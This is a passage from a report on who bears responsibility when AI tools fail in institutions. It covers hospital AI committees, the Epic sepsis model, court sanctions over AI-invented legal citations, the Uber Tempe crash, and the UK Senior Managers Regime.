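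One of these projects, Sepsis Watch, also assigned staff to act on the tool's output. Duke trained its rapid response nurses to watch the predictions on a tablet and call emergency doctors about high-risk patients. Compliance with a federal standard for sepsis treatment rose from 31 to 64 percent. This only compares the periods before and after the change, so other improvements at Duke may have contributed, and the standard measures treatment steps, not deaths. But the division of work is clear, and the nurses had the time and information to do their part.

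Another project failed even though senior staff wanted it. The leaders of Duke's intensive care unit asked for a tool to identify heart attack patients who could safely go elsewhere. Emergency doctors had to enter the data by hand, while the intensive care unit got most of the benefit, and the doctors overwhelmingly ignored the tool. A committee that reviewed only the tool's accuracy would have found no problem.

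**Stanford Health Care** tries to predict whether a tool will be useful before installing it. Its reviewers simulate its benefits given the staff available to respond, estimate its costs, look for ethical conflicts and plan the monitoring. In 2024, Stanford's team reported six such assessments, and two of the tools had moved on to planning and implementation. Stanford had not necessarily refused the other four, and some may still have been under discussion.

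This kind of review can be slow. An earlier Stanford audit of models that help plan end-of-life care took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

**North Country Hospital** in Newport, Vermont, is a small rural hospital with no data science department. In early 2025, its doctors asked whether patients had to consent to the use of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The hospital's ethics committee said they should, and recommended a permanent group to deal with such questions. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, explains how the resulting AI committee works.

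Staff who want a tool fill out a form that names its "business owner". The committee then recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral; refusal isn't a listed option. Administrative tools that don't affect patient care can go through a faster review. After approval, the business owner has to report results to the committee, and the hospital re-evaluates the tool every year and after major upgrades.

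This gives every approved tool an owner, which the 2024 survey did not find in most hospitals. The weakness is that a business owner who asked for a tool will often want it to succeed. If overseers should be independent, as Thompson argues, someone else should check the figures, although a small hospital may struggle to find that person.

Batchelder and Dale don't say how many tools the committee has reviewed, refused or withdrawn. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article, so it isn't an independent assessment.

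### The missing numbers

Most of the figures needed to judge these committees don't appear in their published accounts:

| Institution | Tools | Stopped before use | Withdrawn later | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health | 10 deployments | 1 | 2, both no longer needed | Not given |
| Duke | 52 models under oversight | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Stanford | 6 assessments | Unclear, at most 4 | Not given | 8 to 10 months for one earlier audit |
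| North Country | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Even a complete count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A committee that refuses nothing may approve everything it sees, or may persuade staff to fix or drop weak proposals before a vote. It would be more useful to know how often an approved tool got worse and how long the committee then took to act.

The delay can greatly increase the number of missed patients. In the earlier example of a hospital where 500 patients deteriorate each year, the alert would miss about four more patients a month if its miss rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent. If the rate doubled just after a review, there would be about 50 extra misses by the time the committee looked again a year later, or about 12 if it looked after three months.

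Checking more often helps only up to a point. In three months, about 125 patients would deteriorate, and the committee would expect 12 or 13 misses from a normal alert and 25 from the failing one. That difference is usually too large to be chance. In one month, it would expect about four misses or about eight, and could easily mistake a failing alert for a normal one, or the reverse. For this alert, a hospital would do well to count misses every quarter and investigate particularly serious ones immediately.

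A large hospital in Hebei Province, China, temporarily suspended one of its AI-supported services until it had settled who could authorize updates. This is a rare example of stopping an AI system because nobody had clear authority over it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026), which reports the suspension, follows the hospital's AI program over 18 months, using 17 internal documents and other materials. Some of the researchers had helped to document the program as it developed, and their figures measure how much patients used it but not whether it helped them.

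Hospitals have plenty of advice on setting up committees. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues found 19 frameworks for governing health care AI. Sixteen covered maintenance and monitoring, but only six came from original research. Seventeen scored three or less on a one-to-seven scale of how well they dealt with practical implementation. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic hospitals, so they proposed a five-level scale that lets a hospital choose goals that match its resources.

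### Why one clinician couldn't have caught the Epic sepsis model

An older case shows why the institution has to track a model's results. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

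At the alert threshold studied, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent of all patients with sepsis.

Epic's own information had suggested that the model was much more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is how often a model gives a higher score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Epic reported 76 to 83 percent on this measure, while the Michigan team found 63 percent.

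A nurse at this hospital who cared for 150 of these patients in a year would see about 27 alerts. Three or four would be right, so she might well notice the false alarms. About ten of her patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss six or seven of them, many of whom would fall ill on someone else's shift.

Even if she learned what happened to all ten, she couldn't conclude much. A model that catches 33 percent of cases could easily catch anywhere from one to six out of ten by chance, so she might estimate its rate at 10 percent or 60 percent. With 2,552 cases, the hospital can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

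The hospital can also find out when the warnings came. A later Michigan study, from 2024, found that the model ranked patients correctly 62 percent of the time when it used only data from before they met the criteria for sepsis. With only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53 percent, barely better than guessing. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect a serious infection. A doctor who saw a high score for a sick patient might therefore think the model had confirmed her judgment, when the score partly reflected what she had already done.

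Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying that hospitals needed to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. The objection is partly fair, but it also shows how the adjustment could go undone. Epic expected hospitals to make it, while a hospital that trusted Epic's accuracy figures had little reason to think it was necessary.

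### Ethics boards that could only advise

A committee can also know about a problem but have no power to act on it. This happened to ethics boards at two technology companies, although the boards advised on products rather than on tools for the companies' own staff.

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council could only advise, and the company could abolish it at will. Google kept its internal reviews and its published AI principles. In February 2025, it removed from those principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance.

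Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board with more influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. It later set up a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

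Axon followed its AI ethics board's advice in 2019 but ignored the board's vote in 2022, so the board's influence depended on what the company wanted. Resignations by board members achieved what the vote had not, but a board can use that tactic only once.

A hospital committee that makes recommendations has the same weakness if executives have already paid for a tool or announced it publicly. The hospital could instead let the committee switch off any tool immediately and require a named executive to give written reasons for switching it back on. Executives could still overrule the committee, but the hospital would have a record of who did so and why.

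### Guidance, certificates and accreditation

Outside bodies have begun to advise hospitals on what their committees should do. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and regular reports to the hospital's board. It also makes recommendations on privacy, data security, monitoring, error reporting, bias and staff training.

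The advice on monitoring directly addresses the failure in the alert case. Under this advice, hospitals should have a policy that identifies who is responsible for monitoring AI tools locally, and should discuss that responsibility with sellers when negotiating contracts. They should also check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork. A hospital that took this seriously would have assigned someone to track the alert's misses. However, a hospital could also follow the wording by listing four responsible bodies without giving any of them a specific task.

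The guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues assessed it. They expect it to affect lawsuits anyway, because courts consider respected guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A doctor sued over an AI error could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. That would be sensible at a large hospital with its own analysts, but it could give a small hospital a duty it lacks the resources to perform, although courts may make allowances for that.

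Hospitals also have a new place to send the voluntary error reports that the guidance recommends. The patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. It certifies organizations rather than individual tools, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains, and a hospital can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it. Reviewers may check whether the hospital has written rules on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for reducing risks and bias, and training for staff, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

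CHAI had published "playbooks" a few days earlier to help hospitals put the guidance into practice. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health care organizations contributed to them, including community health centers and academic hospitals. The playbooks might help small hospitals most, since copying a policy takes much less work than writing one, but these hospitals would still need people to carry it out.

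Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, was the first organization to earn the certificate. Its announcement says the Joint Commission evaluated areas including oversight, privacy safeguards, monitoring and training, but it gives no error rates, number of tools stopped or results for patients. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that the network had already been refining its oversight for years. The certificate may therefore recognize good work already under way, and it's too early to say whether certification makes other hospitals safer.

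The American College of Radiology's new accreditation program will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, Jeffries (2026) reported on December 2 in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. ARCH-AI, the less demanding program that preceded it, let facilities take part by attesting to their own compliance when it launched (American College of Radiology, 2024).

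The College also runs a registry that tracks how well radiology algorithms perform. It can help a practice discover that a new scanner, a different way of taking images or a change in its patients has made an algorithm less accurate. Four health systems were fully using the registry and dozens more were preparing to join, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The hospital alert failed because of this kind of change in patients, and the hospital had no similar tool to detect it.

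### Whether anyone measures the results

A hospital with excellent oversight procedures can still be using an alert that works poorly. To know whether oversight protects patients, someone has to measure how well the tools work in that hospital, and then whether fewer patients come to harm.

The 2025 guidance advises hospitals to test their tools and assess relevant outcomes themselves. The certificate covers whether a hospital has a monitoring process, but the published descriptions don't mention a maximum error rate or a requirement to publish results. The radiology accreditation will also examine monitoring. Only the registry is designed to measure the tools' performance directly, and it doesn't track injuries.

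Procedures still matter, because nobody can measure a miss rate without being assigned the job and given the time and data to do it. But the history of credentialing shows that hospitals with detailed rules don't always follow them. A reviewer will learn less from reading a monitoring policy than from picking three tools at random and asking what last quarter's error counts were, who examined them and what that person did next.

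Comparing similar hospitals would give better evidence, and the radiology pilot sites offer a good opportunity to do so. For several months before accreditation begins, the College could record how many findings the sites' AI tools miss and how many of those misses the radiologists catch. It could then collect the same figures at facilities still waiting to join. If misses fell at the accredited sites and stayed the same elsewhere, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to pay for accreditation than the certificate alone.

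## What courts and employers have done when staff relied on AI

Many courts have had to decide whether to hold a law firm or its lawyers responsible for AI errors, because AI tools sometimes invent legal cases and lawyers have cited them to judges without checking that they exist. Few courts have had to make that decision about a hospital and a nurse.

An invented case citation is unusually easy to catch because the other side can look it up and find nothing, and the document names the lawyers who filed it. When a hospital alert misses patients, there is no similar record of the error or who was responsible. Employers also settle many claims and discipline many employees in private. Published cases therefore include too many obvious mistakes by individuals and too few of the less visible failures by institutions, so we can't tell from them who usually takes the blame. They are still useful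 because the judges had to explain why they penalized one party and spared another.

### Two law firms that trusted each other

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against her insurer, State Farm. In April 2025 they sent a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over evidence. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. In sworn statements in the record of *Lacey v. State Farm* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the lawyers explain how the mistakes got through.

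Trent Copeland, a senior lawyer at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial when he used three AI tools to help research an outline for a brief. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools.

| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, Ellis George | Sent the outline without checking its citations | That someone had checked the final brief |
| Keian Vahedy, K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked only the cases he had found himself | That Ellis George had checked the cases in the outline |
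| Ryan Keech, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft without checking its citations | That Ellis George would check them before filing |

Each had a reason for his assumption. Copeland understood that the others were doing their own research. Vahedy used to work at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Keech knew that Ellis George had agreed to finalize and file the brief. The hospital committee and the nurse relied on each other in much the same way.

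K&L Gates had a strict policy that blocked lawyers from using legal AI tools unless they had trained on them at the firm. Neither Vahedy nor Keech had access, but the AI's mistakes arrived in an email from another firm. Restricting who can use AI doesn't protect staff who receive its output from someone else, such as a nurse reading notes drafted by another hospital's AI system.

Wilner couldn't verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They fixed those two, but the new version they sent him still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He considered this perhaps the worst failure, because the lawyers already knew something had gone wrong with their research.

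He ordered the two firms, jointly and severally, to pay State Farm $31,100. He also threw out the brief and refused Lacey's requests for evidence. He called the episode a "collective debacle", accepted the lawyers' apologies and penalized none of them individually. Lacey paid none of the money, but she lost the dispute over evidence because of a mistake she had no part in.

### A partner who ignored his firm's AI policy

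Two months later, a judge in Alabama punished lawyers at Butler Snow but not the firm itself. The firm was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons, in a lawsuit by a prisoner named Frankie Johnson. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two motions and added them without checking. Five citations in the motions were invented or wrong.

William Cranford had drafted both motions. He proofread Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led their group, approved one motion about 15 minutes after receiving it and never reviewed the other.

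Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required its lawyers to get written permission from a group leader before using tools like ChatGPT for research, and to check the results fully. An AI committee at the firm was also drafting a more detailed policy. Reeves admitted that he knew the rule and broke it.

In her *Sanctions Order* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded the lawyers Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. She didn't fine them, because modest fines had become common and hadn't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. She released their firm without sanction, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent this misconduct.

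Manasco's decision about the firm is open to question, because Butler Snow had a good rule about AI but no clear rule about the final check. Lunsford said that in his group, whoever added a citation was expected to have checked it, so he wouldn't have expected Cranford to check a partner's additions. When Reeves didn't check the citations he added, nobody else did. The firm's general counsel told Manasco that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it.

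Manasco treated this as Lunsford's personal failing, because he had "assumed that someone else would check". But a firm is also responsible for how its groups check their work. Butler Snow seems to have accepted that responsibility, since it promised a new procedure to confirm every citation before filing.

The firm also paid for an outside investigation, in which 28 lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases. This helped persuade Manasco not to suspend the three lawyers. Organizations rarely measure how many errors their staff have let through, and this firm began only after the scandal.

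The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama has continued to treat invented citations severely. In March 2026, the judge in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026) relied on *Johnson v. Dunn* in calling for a serious sanction after a lawyer cited quotations that ChatGPT and another AI tool had made up. Four days later, the court granted sanctions in another AI case, *Rivera v. Triad* (2026). A lawyer in that case also had to answer the charge that he hadn't kept his client informed about the disciplinary proceedings.

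### Signing a document without reading it

Cranford at least read the motions he signed. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, two lawyers paid fines over a document they had never seen.

The Wadsworth family was suing Walmart and an electric bike company over a fire. In January 2025 their lawyers asked the court to exclude some evidence and cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. Rudwin Ayala had drafted the request and uploaded it to an AI tool owned by his firm, Morgan & Morgan, with instructions such as "add more case law". He had never used AI this way. The request carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, his supervisor Michael Morgan, and Taly Goody, a local lawyer from another firm.

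The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (US District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) explains that a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and can't delegate that duty to a colleague. The judge called Morgan's trust in Ayala "understandable" but still fined him. A quick look might have made Morgan or Goody suspicious, because the invented citations lacked page references and full dates.

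The rule makes it hard for lawyers to escape responsibility by blaming each other. But none of the three lawyers who signed in this case checked the tool's output, because Ayala trusted the tool and the other two trusted Ayala.

The rule is fair to lawyers because they can easily follow it. Looking up nine cases doesn't take long, and Manasco likewise stressed that Cranford could have discovered the problem with little effort. A hospital could reasonably ask a doctor to read and sign an AI-drafted note if she has time to read it, but it would be unfair to make a nurse sign for the accuracy of an alert whose results she can't see.

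### Why only the firms in *Lacey* paid

Every organization in these cases except Goody's firm had given staff some AI training or an AI policy, so whether staff had either can't explain why only Ellis George and K&L Gates paid.

| Case | Penalized | Not penalized | Main reason for sparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Both firms | All the individual lawyers | The failure was collective, and the lawyers apologized sincerely |
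| *Johnson* | The partner who used ChatGPT, the lawyer who filed the motions and their group leader | The firm | The firm had taken reasonable precautions |
| *Wadsworth* | The drafter and, less severely, the two other signers | Both firms | One firm had trained its staff and added safeguards, and the other firm's lawyer had no part in the drafting |

In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". This is similar to vicarious liability.

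That rule didn't apply in *Johnson*, because it excludes motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco had to use the court's general power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something close to it, so she looked at whether Butler Snow itself had behaved that badly. If Reeves had put the same citations into another kind of motion, the firm would probably have needed to show exceptional circumstances. *Johnson* is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a good AI policy protects an employer.

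Wilner applied a similar standard of bad faith in *Lacey*, but he considered the lawyers' conduct together. Copeland hid the AI's role, K&L Gates didn't check his research, and the lawyers sent a second faulty brief after a warning. In *Johnson*, Manasco assessed each person separately. This difference probably mattered more than the apologies, because the lawyers in both cases apologized.

In *Wadsworth*, Rule 11 did apply, and the judge could have ordered the firms to explain themselves. He chose not to, mainly because Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala had. The firm had also started making lawyers acknowledge before each session that they must verify the AI's answers, and the judge would probably have ordered similar measures.

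The training probably didn't deserve so much credit. Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, says that Ayala attended it in November 2024, when the firm introduced the tool. Two months later, Ayala thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs. If a lawyer with 15 years' experience could misunderstand something so basic, the firm should have tested what its lawyers had learned.

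The new acknowledgment may not help much either, since on-screen reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's experiments. But the next lawyer will find it harder to claim ignorance, so the acknowledgment may protect the firm more than its clients.

### What an English court expects of leaders

England's High Court has warned that it will expect more of the people who run legal organizations. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented Frederick Ayinde, who was seeking temporary housing from Haringey, a London council. The charity instructed Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, who cited five cases that didn't exist.

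The council's lawyer asked for copies, and the law centre's paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, repeatedly asked Forey for them. Forey instead drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, told Hussain to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it.

In April 2025 a judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required a referral to their professional regulators. In June, two senior judges in the High Court examined the lawyers' conduct again in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They cleared Hussain completely because internal emails and notes of telephone calls showed that she had passed on every concern and followed Amadigwe's instructions. The first judge couldn't have known this because legal privilege had kept the records confidential.

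Forey denied using AI, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing it. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it, both of which would be contempt of court. They decided not to begin contempt proceedings, partly because of questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

Forey said that nobody had checked her written work, while her chambers, the group of barristers she was training with, denied that her supervision was inadequate. The law centre didn't check barristers' citations because it relied on their expertise. This was understandable given its limited staff and heavy caseload, but it left a trainee's work without a reliable check. Amadigwe has since told his colleagues to verify every citation.

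The judges then told the profession that managing partners and heads of chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and complies with their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this kind, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether those leaders have done so.

Under that standard, sending staff a policy isn't enough. A court could ask Butler Snow who checked its partners' citations, and ask Morgan & Morgan whether Ayala had understood his training. But the judges didn't penalize any leader for failing to meet the standard, so its force depends on future rulings.

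### An employee who took her manager's advice

An employee has a stronger defense when her employer encouraged her to use AI and never told her the limits. A court in Beijing's Chaoyang district recently decided such a case, according to a November report in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* ("When employees use AI at work, who is responsible for mistakes?") (母, 2026).

Ms. Wu, an in-house lawyer at an insurance company, used an outside AI tool on a manager's recommendation to process internal documents. The company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules. A court ordered the company to continue her contract and pay her lost wages, performance pay and the rest of her year-end bonus.

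Zhou Yuan, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains the result by noting that Wu was trying to do her job better, on a manager's advice. The company had no clear ban on using AI in this way and had given no training on it, and no secrets had leaked. This is an academic's analysis, and it doesn't establish which fact was decisive. Wu might have lost if a customer's data had become public.

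He Ping, a law professor at Wuhan University of Technology, proposes as a general principle that an employer shouldn't punish someone for breaking a rule it hasn't announced in advance. The professor also advises employees to get written permission before putting internal material into an AI tool. A manager's spoken recommendation can be hard to prove once a dispute begins.

Wu's case concerned confidentiality rather than a wrong output, so it doesn't show how the court would treat an employee who relied on an AI's mistake.

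In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Canadian employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe says she thinks discipline is appropriate when an employee ignores a policy, or sends a client an AI system's answer without reviewing it and causes serious damage. She distinguishes this from an employee who followed the rules and checked the answer but still made a mistake. Discipline is also harder to justify if the employer hasn't provided approved tools, training and rules.

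Even so, 43 percent of the 8,800 employees in an IBM survey said that they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to the same article. This doesn't mean that their employers punished them, and Lapointe warns against equating blame with unfair discipline.

Fear of blame still matters if it stops people from speaking up. In the survey, 41 percent of heads of human resources thought that many employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding an AI system. Seventy-six percent of employees felt safe questioning the AI where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions people should make, compared with 43 percent where the human resources department could only advise. The survey doesn't prove that sharing this responsibility would make staff more confident, because better employers may both share it and make staff feel safe in other ways.

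### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

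The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down repeatedly during the trip, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

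The NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its test drivers ineffectively and done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It banned drivers from using phones and filmed them, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also criticized Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had drugs in her system and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

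In March 2019, the prosecutor for another Arizona county, who had taken over the case because the local office had a conflict of interest, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her letter didn't explain why, and it came eight months before the NTSB reached its conclusions about Uber's safety culture.

A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber was not criminally charged over the crash. It had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

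The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits Vasquez. She couldn't change the software or add a second driver, but she could have put her phone away. Her neglect and Uber's were separate failures, and excusing one wouldn't make the other less serious.

### What made one party more responsible than another

Reeves's position was worse because he had broken a clear rule, and Wu's was better because her employer didn't have one. But Uber's ban on phones didn't satisfy the NTSB, because the company rarely checked whether drivers obeyed it. The American judges in the citation cases mostly considered whether a firm had sensible policies and training, because they were deciding who deserved a penalty. The NTSB wanted to prevent another crash, so it looked at whether Uber's precautions worked. A hospital that wants to protect its patients should likewise check whether its precautions work.

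A signature mattered only if the person had authorized it. Daniel Chism, a junior lawyer at Butler Snow, received drafts of the *Johnson* motions by email, and his name appeared on one of them. Manasco released him because he had no supervisory role, hadn't worked on the motions, and hadn't, as far as she could tell, authorized anyone to sign for him. Sending an AI committee a copy of a monthly report might also leave its members free of responsibility. A hospital that wants someone to answer for its alert could have a named person examine and sign each quarter's count of patients the alert missed.

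People who had received a warning, like the lawyers who sent the second brief in *Lacey*, had less of an excuse. Hussain also received warnings, but she passed them on to people with more authority. A nurse who reports in writing that an alert seems unreliable could protect herself in the same way, and her hospital could no longer claim it didn't know.

Authority usually increased responsibility as well. Manasco counted Lunsford's seniority against him because he could have required his team to check every citation. In Tempe, Uber had more power to prevent harm than Vasquez, who could brake only one car. Uber could have put a second person in every car, as it did when it resumed testing. But prosecutors charged only Vasquez, so the party with the most power to prevent harm isn't always the one that faces punishment.

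## Laws and professional rules that write the division down

After the crash in Tempe, investigators and prosecutors had to work out what Uber and its driver should each have done. Some laws and professional rules divide such duties in writing in advance. They differ in who holds each duty, whether that person has the power to perform it, what triggers a penalty, and whether one party's duty excuses the other.

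| Rule | Who holds the duty | Power to perform it | What triggers a penalty | Does it excuse anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (British finance) | A named manager, alongside the firm | Usually considerable | The manager didn't take reasonable steps | No |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Britain) | The company responsible for the self-driving system | Considerable | The car drives unsafely or illegally | Yes, the person in the driving seat, for how the car drives |
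| Article 26 of the AI Act (European Union) | The deploying institution | Considerable, but it needs information from the developer | A breach of duty, even if nobody is hurt | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law | The developer and the deploying institution | Varies | An unlawfully discriminatory decision | No, a court divides the fault between them |
| State medical boards' guidance (United States) | The doctor | Often limited | Failing to apply human judgment to the AI's output | No |

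### A named manager for every part of a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, much the same excuses Thompson had found in government. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

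Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals mainly with how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager. It has to submit a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what the manager is in charge of, and keep a map of how all its managers' responsibilities fit together. The regulators also prescribe some responsibilities that the bank must assign to someone. Anyone who compares the statements with the map can spot a task without an owner before it causes harm. The hospital in the alert case had no such documents, so nobody noticed that the monitoring was missing.

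The regime also covers more junior staff. Each year the bank itself must certify that certain staff who could do significant harm, such as investment advisers, are fit for their jobs. Most employees also have to follow basic conduct rules, including one that requires due skill, care and diligence. An adviser who carelessly passes on an AI system's wrong answer could break that rule, regardless of what her manager did.

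To punish a senior manager for something that went wrong in his department, regulators have to prove that the firm broke a rule, that he was responsible for the activity involved, and that he didn't take the steps someone in his position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A separate rule, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory standards, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains.

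A manager can delegate work, but has to choose someone suitable and monitor the result. Under a similar rule, a hospital executive responsible for the alert could delegate the counting of missed patients, but she would have to choose someone with the time and data to do it, and ask questions if no count arrived.

### Why a regulator fined TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. A company owned by TSB's Spanish parent had built the system and was to run it. The data moved successfully, but the system immediately began to fail. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, and some waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

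As TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca was responsible for the bank's compliance with the rules on outsourcing, and in particular for its relationship with this supplier, according to the Bank of England's announcement of his penalty. City AM's *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports that he "failed to ensure that TSB had itself obtained sufficient assurance" from the supplier before the move.

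The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) fined him £81,620 for breaching Rule 2 between March 7, 2016, the day the regime began, and April 22, 2018. The fine would have been £116,600 without the 30 percent discount he got for settling early.

| | TSB | Carlos Abarca |
|---|---|---|
| Duty beforehand | Manage the move and the supplier properly | Take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly |
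| Compensation to customers | £32.7 million | None |
| Fine | £48.65 million | £81,620 |

The bank and Abarca were both fined, and neither fine excused the other party. The bank, which could afford it, compensated customers, while Abarca had to answer to a regulator for his own part. In the alert case, the hospital could similarly pay the patient while a named executive explained why nobody had monitored the alert.

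*PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the PRA criticized Abarca's own conduct, including how he had reassured TSB's board, and didn't simply punish him for his staff's mistakes. Macfarlanes thought it would be interesting to see whether a future case made a manager liable for misconduct by people who reported to him. That would be much closer to vicarious liability, and harder to justify if the manager had supervised them well.

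Abarca also doesn't look much like someone in a moral crumple zone. He managed the relationship with the supplier, and could have asked for better evidence or told the board that he didn't have it. Blaming the technician who switched the system on would have been easier but much less fair. But the board also approved the move, and fining one executive could lead people to stop asking what the other directors had done. Regulators also took five years to fine him, and he had left the bank by then.

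### Satisfied firms and few fines

Official evaluations of the regime have been favorable. In a PRA survey published in 2020, about 95 percent of firms said the wider regime, including certification and the conduct rules, was having a positive effect on individuals' behavior. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey didn't measure whether banks made fewer harmful mistakes.

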